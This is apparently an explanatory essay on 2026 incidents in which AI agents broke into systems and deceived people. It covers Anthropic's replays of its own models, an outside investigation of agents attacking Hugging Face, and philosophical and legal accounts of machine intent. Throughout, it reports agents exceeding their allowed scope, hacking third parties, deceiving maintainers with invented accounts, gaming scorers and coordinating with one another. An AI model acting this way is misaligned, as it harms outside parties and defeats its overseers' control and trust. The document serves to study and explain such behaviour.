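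| Edit | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the situation is real | 100% |

Whether the model backed off depended on what it believed was real, which favours the explanation that it held a false belief. But in the unedited replays, the model could see the company's real name and nearly always carried on despite this evidence, which suggests biased reasoning or momentum. The 100% figure measures only what the model does after someone has written the right conclusion for it, so it doesn't show how readily the model would reach that conclusion itself.

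We can't infer from the 5.5% figure how long the attack would have lasted. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have had about a 52% chance (1 − 0.945¹³) of stopping within 130 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, a model that carried on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

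Allowing the model to quit had a far greater effect. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model always quit within four turns when restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. It quit within ten turns in 40% of replays when restarted from the point where it was considering whether the internet was real.

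If the model's goal had been to break into systems for its own sake, it would have had no reason to quit when given the chance. The result suggests that it was pursuing the assigned task, and only for as long as the instructions seemed to require it. It quit less often at the later point, as we would expect from momentum, although by then it was also finding reasons to think that it was in a simulation. The new instruction practically invited the model to quit, so obedience may explain some of the effect.

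A real incident also suggests that the lack of an exit mattered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task with a command meant for that purpose, but the command failed because of a setup error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

### A false belief about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different kind of error in an exercise involving a fictional company. After failing to break into the intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name. It stated that the company's website was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the attack with several kinds of added evidence.

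| Added evidence | Only read pages or data | Scanned, altered data or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Record showing a business that was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Message from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, which is unsurprising because the model already believed it was. Evidence that the model lacked permission changed its behaviour a lot. These results suggest that the model had a false belief about what the exercise allowed, and they are evidence against the idea that it would pursue the task whatever the rules were.

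Even so, the model rarely examined this belief. Without being asked, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75% of its answers. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model answered every time that the permission did not cover them.

### Looking inside the model

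The fourth method is to look for mismatches between what a model writes and its internal activity. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, converts the activity at a given point into a paragraph describing it. Another, the template lens, scores how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word.

In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 explicitly mentioned a simulated environment in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubt that it was simulated. In one case, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real page having loaded. The template lens also picked up traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated than in comparison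 sentences (11.6% of token positions against 8.2%).

If these readings are right, the model had doubts that it didn't express, which counts against the idea that it sincerely held a false belief. Anthropic treats the readings as weak evidence. The first tool is itself a model that can make things up, and the second returns only a score for a single word. Some descriptions are also ambiguous. For example, when the model argues that it is in a simulation, "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize the text.

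Reading internal activity is still important because it alone among the four methods could in principle reveal a belief that affects neither the model's words nor its actions. Nobody yet knows exactly what it means for a language model to hold a belief. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a model could be "split-brained", with one belief at one token and another at the next.

### Rebuilding the incidents from scratch

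Replays always start from a history that already contains some of the behaviour. To avoid this, Anthropic built simulated exercises that models played from the beginning. In one, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and the investigators counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or planting malicious code. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of its runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

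In every one of these runs, the model called something about the situation fake. Usually it treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the systems as real and the people it met as bots or actors. A model that mistakes a person for a bot can deceive them without realising they are real.

These runs can't show whether a false belief caused the harm, because the belief was true. The environment was simulated, and a language model wrote the human messages. The program running the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

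Another exercise imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the expectation that rewarding a model for results, however it gets them, can produce agents that ignore limits, although the models may have differed in other ways.

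Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training. It found no single cause, but one contributing factor was the omission of certain training tasks. A legitimate obstacle made these tasks impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had developed the tasks but left them out of the final version's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. When it later trained a version of the model on a wider range of such tasks, the average score for biased reasoning in its tests was about 2.8 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training can therefore affect how likely a model is to reason its way past an obstacle, even if nobody intends to teach it that.

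### A developer assessing its own model

All of these results come from Anthropic, which made the models and chose the experiments. It relied heavily on language models to classify the answers, and its staff couldn't check every classification. The comparisons between conditions are the most trustworthy results, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both sides equally. Absolute figures, such as the 1% of actions in which Mythos 5 treated an output as real, are less reliable.

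Many of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, so the company is less likely to have shaped them in its own favour. Outside confirmation matters more for the company's reassuring conclusions, such as that the models had no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic has published the PyPI transcript, so other researchers can check its reading of the chain of thought. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to staff and further transcripts for an initial eight weeks.

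METR had already called for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for its causes. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

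### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The first outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had much less access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and the messages the agents had sent one another. But they couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test their explanations with replays.

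Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a stranger motive for breaking in than stealing the benchmark's solutions, which was the motive given in early accounts, including The Decoder's. Each task required the agent to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks.

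The agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked, so they continued past the point where an agent that only wanted the answers could have stopped. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason for joining, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

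These percentages are rough because a language model assigned the labels and the investigators didn't check them in detail. The two motives also overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had treated them. The agents' behaviour after they could generate the flags is better evidence for the motive than the labels.

The attack seemed useful to the agents because they were wrong about OpenAI's scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer didn't read transcripts, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had generated. But the agents often didn't think the attack was acceptable. Many wrote that it was outside the scope of the task, and one went on to reason, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By the definition in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, this is misalignment, whereas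 Opus 4.7's attack was closer to a mistake.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others, so pursuit of their own tasks doesn't explain everything either. Several of these agents thought they had little to lose, since they had already seen a flag in a way they expected the scorer to reject. Others described their actions as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents, so helping may have been a habit that carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it.

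The agents were more reluctant to manipulate a person. One found a way to send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating people to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself found the stolen login details that started the attack on Hugging Face. This is a single exchange among more than 70,000 messages and files, but it shows that an agent can ignore one limit while pursuing a task and respect another.

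Resampling could have shown how much the message board contributed to agents joining the attack. Investigators could have restarted agents just before they joined, removed the other agents' messages and counted how many still took part. Without such replays, Wijk and colleagues had to rely on what the agents wrote. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied mostly on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their picture of the agents' motives may be too charitable.

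## Whether changing tactics shows intent

Replays can show what an agent's behaviour depends on, but whether the behaviour was intentional also depends on the definition of intention. In the everyday sense, people intend an outcome when they act in order to bring it about. Someone who claps beside a cot to wake a baby intends to wake it, unlike someone whose sneeze happens to wake it. Precise definitions differ, and a language model can meet one while failing another.

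### Three accounts of intention

The most familiar account explains an intention by a belief and a desire. A woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. Some computer scientists build programs on this pattern, with explicit records of the program's beliefs, desires and commitments. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that such frameworks usually take intention for granted instead of defining it, and that they don't combine easily with systems that learn from data. A language model, for example, has no explicit list of its beliefs.

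In Daniel Dennett's account, an observer who takes the "intentional stance" treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a version of this account, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. The rival, representational view also requires some internal structure that reflects the belief. The paper warns that the intentional stance can be much harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

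Under Ward and colleagues' causal definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew that the fire would do both.

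In symbols, an agent that takes action *a* instead of *b* intends outcome *O* if

E[*U* | *a*] ≤ E[*U* | *b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it]

where *U* measures how good the result is for the agent. A further condition keeps side effects out of *O* by requiring that nothing less than *O* would satisfy the inequality.

Suppose that GPT-4's only aim in the TaskRabbit test was to get help, worth 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Suppose also that its excuse about poor eyesight gets help 90% of the time, because the worker then believes that a person is asking, and that admitting it is a program gets help 20% of the time. If the worker were certain to believe that a person was asking, whatever the model said, the admission would also be worth 0.9. The model would then have no reason to prefer the excuse, so it intended the false belief. The excuse might also make the worker feel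 sorry for the person asking. If sympathy made no difference to the worker's decision, guaranteeing that the worker felt it would leave the admission at 0.2, and the sympathy would be a side effect.

By this definition, an agent intends both its goal and the steps necessary to reach it. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

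What an agent intends also depends on what it believes about the world. In a well-known philosophical example, a man driving to kill his uncle loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, if AISI's agent believed the maintainers were characters in an exercise, it didn't intend to fool real people.

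Definitions of deception differ mainly in whether they require intention. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", also covers honest mistakes, so some philosophers add that the deceiver must intend the false belief and know or believe that it is false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts a language model as deceptive only if it deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves intention out and defines deception as an AI system's signals leading someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. Ward and colleagues include deception among the concepts that depend on intention, so on their account a model deceives someone only if it intends the false belief.

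### The argument from a change of tactics

The argument that an agent acted with intent has five steps:

1. The model failed.
2. It changed tactics in a way that raised its chance of success.
3. The new tactic worked by giving a person a false belief.
4. The best explanation is that the model aimed at that belief as a means.
5. So it acted with intent.

The failure is usually the easiest part to establish, but it has to come before the change of tactics. AISI's agent invented people before anyone objected to its code, so it wasn't responding to an objection. The new tactic doesn't have to succeed, because a failed attempt to fool someone is still an attempt. Ward and colleagues accept this principle, since their definition depends on what the agent expects rather than on what happens.

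### Chance and selective reporting

A change of tactics can look purposeful by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether it trades on inside information and another to decide whether it discloses this to the user. In a quarter of cases, the system trades and conceals it, although nothing in the system selected concealment for its effect on the user. Weighting the coins toward this outcome would make concealment more common but no more deliberate.

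Because language models usually sample their answers, they sometimes produce one that they scored as less likely than another. If a model gives a truthful report a probability of 80% and a false one 20%, about one run in five will produce the false report. Shkolnikov argues that researchers should therefore look at how a model ranks the possible answers, and not only at the one the decoder picked. He applies this to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its own manager. The experiment sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so a single deceptive transcript doesn't show that the model scored deception as more likely than honesty.

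Selective reporting makes the problem worse. If a model produces a convincing lie by accident in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 99% chance that 5,000 runs will contain at least one. A reader who sees only that transcript can't tell whether the model lies regularly or produced the lie by accident.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", she seemed to have combined two words to name something new. But her trainers hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's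 longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Their first example is the TaskRabbit test. Nobody has published its full prompts and transcript, so readers can't tell what hints the model received. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves may simply be mistakes.

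A suspicious transcript has been compared to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out. The player may be cheating or may have misjudged one ball, and only a record of many calls can show which. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores incidents that people post online from 0 to 9. A claim with no transcript, screenshot or link gets at most 2 points, and the higher scores go to well-documented cases where an innocent explanation is less plausible. This filters out weak reports but can't show how often such incidents happen, because hardly anyone posts the sessions in which nothing odd happened.

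One reply to these objections is to count how often the behaviour occurs. AISI reported every run of its test, not only the striking ones, and nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 showed the behaviour, too many to dismiss as a freak result. Resampling experiments go further by estimating how probable each continuation is, which answers most of Shkolnikov's worry about single samples.

A long series of well-chosen steps is also unlikely to be luck, but it is weaker evidence of intent than it would be if the steps were independent. The momentum effect makes a second message from a false account more probable after the first. Five deceptive steps would all occur in only one run out of 100,000 if each had an independent 10% chance, so treating them as independent can make the series look much less probable than it is.

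### False beliefs without a model of the reader

A misprinted timetable gives passengers false beliefs about trains, although nothing in the timetable represents a passenger. Similarly, a language model that has learned how people write can give readers false beliefs about who is writing. Meta's assistant could have misled parents in this way when it claimed to have a child. So a tactic can work through a false belief even if the model doesn't represent the person who holds it. This undermines the next step of the argument, which infers an aim from the effect of the words.

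Some evidence suggests that models can take account of what others know. Thilo Hagendorff found that newer language models did much better than older ones on tasks about false beliefs and deception. Shkolnikov objects that the prompts spelled out what each character knew and set a goal that only deception could achieve. The models had to reason about the characters' knowledge, but they didn't have to infer it or come up with the aim of deceiving someone.

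Shkolnikov's own experiments, a guessing game and a version of the stock-trading scenario, used two families of open models. Some behaviour that looked deceptive lacked the mechanism that people might infer from it. But other tests gave direct evidence that changing what the recipient knows can change how strongly a model favours a deceptive answer. The work is a single preprint by an independent researcher, and it doesn't cover the models involved in the 2026 incidents.

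AISI's agent waited before posting from its second account, which suggests that it was reasoning about what the maintainer would think. But the delay could also be a learned pattern, since people who run fake accounts use the same trick and other people write about it. Investigators could test this by telling the agent that the maintainer already knows it runs both accounts. An agent that is reasoning about the maintainer should then drop the second account, while one that is following a pattern might keep using it.

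### Whether the false belief was the aim

Nobody can directly observe what a language model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, the outcome was probably part of the reason for its original behaviour.

In one experiment, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that it was a good choice, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting at a banana. By the experiment's test for intent, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend them to say "apple".

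The test can mislead because changing a prompt to guarantee one outcome can easily change something else. In another example, GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, a literal reading of the test would imply that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence helped the model recognise what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

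Ward and colleagues also apply the test to a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The program had learned to go to the end of the level and collected the coin as a side effect, although it seemed to be aiming for the coin. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end. An agent that says false things while getting past an obstacle could likewise be aiming at something other than creating a false belief.

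Shkolnikov proposes a comparison that needs no access to the model's values. In the stock-trading scenario, there are two ways to give a false report, and only one of them pays:

| What the model did | Says it made the insider trade | Says it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Made the trade | True, and puts its gains at risk | False, and protects its gains |
| Didn't make the trade | False, with nothing to gain | True |

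If a model's false answers are mainly denials of trades it has made, where a false answer brings an advantage, that is evidence that the advantage affects its choice. A model that gives false answers equally often whether or not they bring an advantage is merely unreliable. According to Shkolnikov, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* asked models whether one entity could contact another under stated rules, and treated a different imbalance, unequal error rates on connected and broken chains, as a sign of deceptive intention. A general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same imbalance, even if the model gained nothing from a wrong answer.

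Asking the model afterwards why it lied is less reliable than reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model runs at temperature 0 until the user asks for the number, and the decoder samples only the final answer, repeated games can produce different numbers. The model was in the same state in every game until then, so it can't have settled on a different number in each. A model may likewise produce a reason for its lie only when asked. GPT-4's reasoning in the TaskRabbit test doesn't have this weakness, because it came before the excuse.

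### Role play and pressure

Another explanation is that the model was playing a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe what language models do as role play, and Summerfield and colleagues build on this. They argue that a language model has no single personality of its own and that a prompt can make it take on many. They compare it to an actor who plays a gangster. The character is willing to break a rival's kneecaps, but this shows nothing about what the actor wants or how the actor behaves at home.

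The analogy raises doubt about whether a model would deceive people outside a particular scenario, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that the false belief was the aim. A fraudster who pretends to be a bank manager is also playing a part, and he wants his victim to believe it. An actor's audience knows that the play is fiction, but the maintainers in AISI's test had no such warning. If a character's lies stop once they would no longer help, they pass the test by Ward and colleagues whether or not anyone is behind the character. The exercise also cast AISI's agent only as an attacker, and nobody told it to play the people it invented.

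Prompts and tasks can also push a model towards deception. Summerfield and colleagues point to a study in which models were instructed to achieve their goal "at all costs", and to Anthropic's blackmail experiment, where the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. They suspect that such results seem alarming largely because of the menacing stories around them. A model instructed to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might sometimes recommend each. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, though the conflict between goals would have the same form as in many studies of scheming.

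Pressure of this kind doesn't rule out intention. An employee who fakes sales figures to meet an impossible target is responding to pressure, but still intends the boss to believe the figures. Impossible tasks help explain why AISI's agent looked for improper methods, but not why it chose methods that depended on what a maintainer believed. Pressure mainly affects what we can predict, because a model that deceives only in a contrived situation with no legitimate way to succeed may never deceive in ordinary work.

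Shkolnikov also argues that a model may reuse a strategy from its prompt or its training data, so its behaviour doesn't show that it developed deception independently. Similarly, someone who reads out a misleading script deceives the listener, but the script's author devised the deception. This is a good objection to claims that deception arose in the model from nothing. It doesn't show that a model lacked intent on a given occasion, since people also learn most of their tricks from others. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead but allows the objective behind it to come from outside.

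AISI said of its test that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". The phrase is misleading in one sense, because the invented reviewers were a means of getting the code approved. The destruction of Alice's car, by contrast, was a by-product of Bob's fire because it did nothing to get him the money. AISI went straight on to call the behaviour "goal-directed deception", so it probably meant that nobody had told the agent to deceive and that the agent didn't deceive as an end in itself. The agent could still have aimed at the false belief.

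### From functional to mental intention

If replays show that an agent lies only when the lie would get it past an obstacle, the agent has an intention in a functional sense, because its behaviour depends on the outcome as an intentional act would. This does not establish whether it also has an intention in the sense that people do.

The functional sense of intent is very broad. A thermostat leaves the heater off if the room is certain to be warm anyway, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues admit that their test covers a wide range of systems, and say it suits systems better the more closely they resemble rational agents. They prove that the test matches their original definition of intent when an agent makes the best choice however its situation changes, and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough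 for the test to be useful, but say it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

The thermostat isn't a serious problem for someone who follows Dennett. On this view, having intentions is just a matter of behaving in ways that others can predict by attributing intentions. Attributing them to a thermostat helps us predict almost nothing that we couldn't predict from its wiring diagram, whereas attributing them to an agent can help us predict what it will try next. People who hold the representational view want evidence from inside the system. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar demand for deception, which they say requires a system to mislead someone while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. They also warn against loose use of words such as "knows". A model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use doesn't, for that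 reason alone, know that it is being tested, just as an image classifier that tells indoor scenes from outdoor ones doesn't know where its own computer is.

Other researchers think the functional sense is enough for judging risk. *AI Deception* takes this approach, as do Peter Park and colleagues, who define AI deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Poker programs that bluffed cost gamblers money whether or not they meant to deceive, and malicious code would have done the maintainer in AISI's test the same damage whatever the reason for the messages.

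This argument is convincing about harm that has already happened, but to predict future harm we also need to know what the behaviour depends on. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that can scheme but always complies is less dangerous than one that tends to scheme, because you can tell the compliant one what to do. Functional intention captures that difference, so a risk assessment needs evidence about it, but not a theory of machine minds.

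Some writers call models' behaviour "goal-like" or "deception-like" to avoid implying that a model has a mind or came up with a goal itself. This caution is reasonable when the evidence is a single transcript, but the suffix helps only if writers say what evidence would justify dropping it. Ward and colleagues make the same complaint about a definition of manipulation in which a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. They find the phrase unclear, and their test gives it a meaning that researchers can test experimentally.

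Newspapers began covering the disagreement after the incidents of July 2026. The Star's *Is AI ‘scheming’ against us?*, a reprint of an August New York Times article, quotes Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, saying that models sometimes try to hide from people and avoid being caught. Chris Painter, the president of METR, called the attack on Hugging Face a large-scale case of reward hacking and attributed such behaviour to how developers train models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation company Arena, said that some people treat an AI as an independent agent and others see it as just software. Schoen and Painter may not disagree, since training on rewards could well produce a model that conceals what it does.

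Summerfield and colleagues wrote a year before these events and expected several objections. They argued that a chain of thought suggests scheming but doesn't reveal it directly, since the text may reflect only part of the process behind the answer. They also rejected the argument that the danger justifies accepting weaker evidence, because the importance of a result shouldn't affect how researchers assess it. They conceded that the comparison with chimpanzees is imperfect in one respect, because chimpanzees' abilities were fixed and those of AI models are growing quickly.

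The newer evidence addresses part of the criticism from Summerfield and colleagues. The agents in the 2026 incidents acted on real systems, and Anthropic's replays compared conditions much as the critics had recommended. However, nobody has published replays of AISI's test that vary what the maintainers believed, so the claim that the agent was trying to influence their beliefs still rests mainly on how people interpret its transcript.

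### What the word changes in law

Courts have to decide who pays for damage caused by an AI system without settling whether the system really has intentions. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that intent in law has never been just a matter of someone's state of mind. The philosopher John Searle held that computers have at most derived intentionality, in which any meaning in their states comes from their designers. Gervais and Nay reply that this hardly matters in court, because the law already attributes intent to companies, which have no minds.

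In contract law, intent determines whether someone has agreed to a deal. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant to sell. American statutes also recognize contracts that software makes without a person reviewing them, and the intent comes from the decision to use the software. By this reasoning, a company whose AI agent hires a worker online could owe the worker a fee whether or not the agent intends anything.

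In criminal law, how much blame someone deserves depends partly on intent. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Bob burned his garage on purpose, knowing that the fire would destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues say that he didn't intend to destroy the car, but he could still be legally to blame because he destroyed it knowingly. Gervais and Nay oppose finding a machine guilty because no court can blame or punish it in a morally meaningful way. They would ask instead whether the people who released the system consciously disregarded a serious risk.

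Intent also affects liability for harm that someone could have foreseen. In American tort law, a person can count as having intended a harm if they knew it was substantially certain to follow from their actions. Deliberate design choices can also affect liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The court allowed claims about the chatbot's design to proceed and didn't treat its lack of consciousness as decisive.

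Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much it does on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where people use it. A system's conduct might meet the standard for awarding compensation but not the standard for a crime. In every case, responsibility falls on people or companies, and the system gains no rights.

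Gervais and Nay support the second factor with an experiment in which an agent had to build a web server while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and regularly invented budget limits and costs not in their instructions. Companies are generally liable for false statements that their agents make within their authority, so Gervais and Nay conclude that a company should expect such bluffs and answer for them.

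These experiments are weak evidence about intent. Negotiators often invent budget limits, so the agents may have been repeating a familiar tactic. Claude Code designed and ran both experiments and made the first assessment of the results, with little human involvement. The experiments better support the legal argument, which concerns what a company could have foreseen, because a company can foresee that an agent will bluff without knowing whether the agent intends to deceive.

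If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code in AISI's test, a court that followed Gervais and Nay would have asked what AISI knew when it gave the agents open internet access. The court wouldn't have had to decide whether Mythos 5 intended to fool anyone. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as newer ones became more capable.
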